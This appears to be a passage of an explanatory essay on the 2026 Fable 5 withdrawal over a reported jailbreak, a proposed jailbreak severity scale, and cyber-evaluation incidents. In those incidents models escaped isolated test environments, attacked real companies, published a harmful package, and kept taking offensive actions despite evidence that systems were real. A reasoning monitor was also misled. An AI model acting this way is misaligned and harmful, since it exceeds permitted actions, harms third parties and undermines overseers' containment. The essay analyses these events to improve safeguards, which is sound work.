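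Developers give a similar reason for continuing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), summarises their view that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. If that is true, a careful company that withholds its model may only leave the market to a careless one. Withholding the model would also deprive defenders of a tool that could help them find and repair weaknesses.

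This reply is stronger for a model that rivals will soon match than for one well ahead of them, because delaying the latter gives everyone more time to prepare. Even if the reply is right, an irreversible failure still can't be corrected. Soares says he is not confident about whether it is moral to build such a system if others would build it less safely. But he argues that any company that takes on the task has an even greater duty to do all it can to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice.

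## How both forms of claim fared in the incidents of 2026

Anthropic chose to release Claude Fable 5, but three days later the US government made the company withdraw it because of one reported jailbreak. People disagreed about what the jailbreak had refuted. A few weeks after the withdrawal, AI companies began to disclose that models under test had broken into real computer systems. The testers had relied on a claim of impossibility that turned out to be false.

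### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had judged less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class.

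On 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration. Accounts of the next day differ. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to take the model down and no earlier warning of a threat to national security. Officials said they had spent hours that day asking the company to cooperate.

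That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

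### What each side argued

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated the company's position from the model's launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and other jailbreaks narrow, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. It kept customers' data for 30 days to help with this. It said these measures made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market.

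This is a bounded claim, but Anthropic did not put a number on its ceiling, T, which is the risk of existing models, and used the word "quickly" instead of specifying a grace period, d. On 12 June, therefore, the company and the government had no agreed deadline for judging whether Anthropic was responding too slowly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. On that account, officials objected to the company's response at least as much as to the jailbreak.

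The government also had a reason to be stricter with this model than with others. Fable 5 has all the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a serious breach would give the public a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. AISI found that jailbroken models answer almost as accurately as unprotected ones, which supports this concern. An administration official said other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

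Anthropic replied that this breach exposed nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

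Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that dozens of security experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the ban.

Anthropic also argued that developers could release almost no new leading models if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak. The testing record supports this, since by the end of 2025 AISI had found even universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The government could answer that it would apply the standard only to models at least as capable as Mythos, but other developers were likely to reach that level soon and would then face the same problem.

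### Which claim the bypass refuted

| Claim | Effect of Amazon's report |
|---|---|
| Nobody can get past Fable 5's safeguards | Refuted, but Anthropic had not claimed this |
| Testers have found no universal jailbreak | Not refuted |
| The safeguards keep abilities unique to Mythos from the public | Not refuted by the results that Anthropic described |
| Fable 5 is about as risky as existing models | Not refuted, if weaker models could do the same tasks |
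| Anthropic will stop successful attacks quickly | Disputed, because the claim had no deadline |

The third claim matters most for the government's argument. Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, but not the most an attacker could have obtained with the same method. A more direct test would have used the method on tasks that only Mythos could do.

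Anthropic said the method might go no further because the bypass had reached only the safety margin around the requests its classifiers are meant to stop. But officials who had just learned of the bypass could not easily check that explanation in a day.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A claim of impossibility would still fail, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic said any information that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls anyway, in effect accepting a reduced risk.

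### What the fix cost

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. If programmers sent 10 million harmless requests a day to Fable 5, each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share blocked would affect another 10,000 requests a day. The weaker Opus 4.8 would still answer them.

Anthropic's users faced these false alarms because the safeguards were meant to block a bypass that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers no new ability but, according to the government, opened a route to much more dangerous abilities. Anthropic later reduced false alarms with Fable 5.1, although that model's safeguards were still more likely to block a request than Opus 5's.

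The suspension was much more disruptive. Customers went without Fable 5 for more than 18 days. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. The order also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, and the government did not approve its return to some American organisations until 26 June.

### Whether the outcome vindicates either side

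The available evidence on severity favours Anthropic. The company reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its July tests, but it ran them after the fix.

The government has a better case on correction. Anthropic ended access for everyone less than five hours after being ordered to act, so it could have paused the model while it investigated, but it chose not to. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, which suggests it saw room for improvement.

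The absence of known harm could mean that the jailbreak was trivial, or that the withdrawal came before attackers could use a serious one. Nolan mentions a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

Both sides would have been better off if Anthropic had stated in advance how severe a jailbreak had to be for it to suspend access, and how quickly it would act. Officials could then have disputed the severity of this jailbreak or the company's speed.

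### A scale for jailbreaks

This dispute led Anthropic to develop a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In July the company published the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
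| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical), but a jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. A reviewer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as a narrow jailbreak that reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or one that developers cannot fix soon.

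On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0 because other models could do the same tasks. If the bypass had exposed abilities unique to Mythos, as the government feared, the capability gain could have been high. The scale would have narrowed much of the disagreement to one score, which an outside laboratory could have tested by comparing the jailbroken model with weaker ones.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A developer could use this to set deadlines. In the following example, with invented figures, a jailbreak at each level causes five times as much harm per day as one at the level below, and the developer will tolerate $250,000 of expected harm from any one jailbreak.

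| Level | Expected harm per day | Longest time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | $1,000 | 250 days |
| CJS-2 | $5,000 | 50 days |
| CJS-3 | $25,000 | 10 days |
| CJS-4 | $125,000 | 2 days |

Here, the time to fix a jailbreak includes the time before anyone notices it, since harm may begin at once. Graded this way, a counterexample adds a certain amount to expected harm, and the developer has a deadline for fixing it.

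Anthropic's draft is less specific. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after it confirms the severity, rather than after the first report.

Developers can also use the scale to make absolute claims. The claim "Nobody has found a CJS-4 jailbreak" would be refuted by a single CJS-4 jailbreak, but not by any number of CJS-1 jailbreaks. Narrowing a claim this way is legitimate if the developer sets the scoring rules before anyone reports a jailbreak.

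The capability-gain axis compares a jailbroken model with whatever other tools exist, so if one company releases a poorly protected model, jailbreaks of every comparable model score as less severe. That makes sense for judging how much one more jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. But if every developer measures its jailbreaks against its competitors' models, the total danger could rise steadily while each jailbreak still scores low.

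### Who assigns the grade

Anthropic proposed using the scale to decide its own responses. Reviewers cannot lower a calculated level, but whoever scores the axes has a lot of influence over the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had found that companies often dispute the severity of jailbreaks reported to them, so a developer that grades its own failures has a conflict of interest.

Four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, CNAS proposed that government agencies do the grading. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on models from different companies. The government would then choose a response in proportion to the risk, such as a simple repair, a requirement that users prove their identity or, in serious cases, an end to public access.

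Testing several companies' models would help assess capability gain, the central issue in the Fable 5 dispute. But a government can have conflicts of interest too. The Trump administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied that this was connected to the export controls. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. The independent clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would avoid leaving the decision to either the government or the companies.

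In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own system for rating AI jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's rating is based on how much capability a jailbreak provides, its scope and how easily attackers can use it.

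A shared scale makes it easier to compare jailbreaks across companies, but it does not make the scores independent. With CVSS, a software supplier and a public database have sometimes published different scores for the same flaw, so outsiders could see the disagreement. AI developers could allow similar scrutiny by publishing the score for each axis along with the overall level.

### Test environments with a way out

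An inability argument requires measuring a model's full ability, so testers often switch off its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. These tests therefore also depend on a claim about access, that the model cannot reach real systems during the test.

Three organisations disclosed incidents in July and August 2026 that showed different ways for such tests to go wrong.

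| Disclosure | What the testers relied on | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | The test environment was isolated | Its models got out through a previously unknown software flaw |
| Anthropic, 30 July | The models had no internet access | A configuration error had left access open |
| AISI, 4 August | A model with internet access would stay within its permitted actions | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet |

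OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its prompts had told the models being tested that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this.

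In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

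One such run was enough to refute the claim that the models had no access. The first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently at that rate, a trial of 5,000 runs would have had about an 81% chance of containing none. A direct check of the network connection could have revealed the problem before the first run.

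Detection was also slow. The earliest of the first three incidents took place in April, but Anthropic found it only in July. The January incident went unnoticed until August. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic, objecting that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the failures. Once Anthropic started looking, it found the first three within about a day, so most of the delay came from not looking. This is a warning for bounded claims, because Anthropic had complete transcripts of these tests and still took months to notice the failures.

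### From a configuration error to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had apparently believed what the prompts told them. By September the company had changed its view, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

The researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and changed the evidence it received. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

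So the tests had also depended on the behavioural claim that a model would not attack real systems if it reached them. Anthropic had seen no sign in its pre-release checks that this claim might be false. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the exercises or trying to hide what they had done.

### What the companies corrected

Anthropic paused its cyber tests of unreleased models, along with some higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The training pause lasted several weeks. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

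In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It introduced a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests to more strongly isolated systems, and asked outside testers to follow several rules:

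- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation begins.
- Under close supervision, have the model look for a way out of the test environment before the real test.
- Check that the task has a solution, since a model with an impossible task may look for one elsewhere.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are permitted.
- Monitor the model throughout, and end the run if it goes beyond what is permitted.

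Anthropic also asked testers to phrase limits as instructions. A configuration error can make the statement "You do not have internet access" false, and the model may then conclude that real systems are simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not there is a connection.

These rules strengthen the claim that a model has no access and add protection in case the claim is false. But the layers may still fail together. Anthropic tried new monitors on the old transcripts. One, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour.

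METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It had already reviewed OpenAI's incident, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Anthropic also tested whether newer models would behave better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore cautions that the figures may not predict what the models would do on the real internet.
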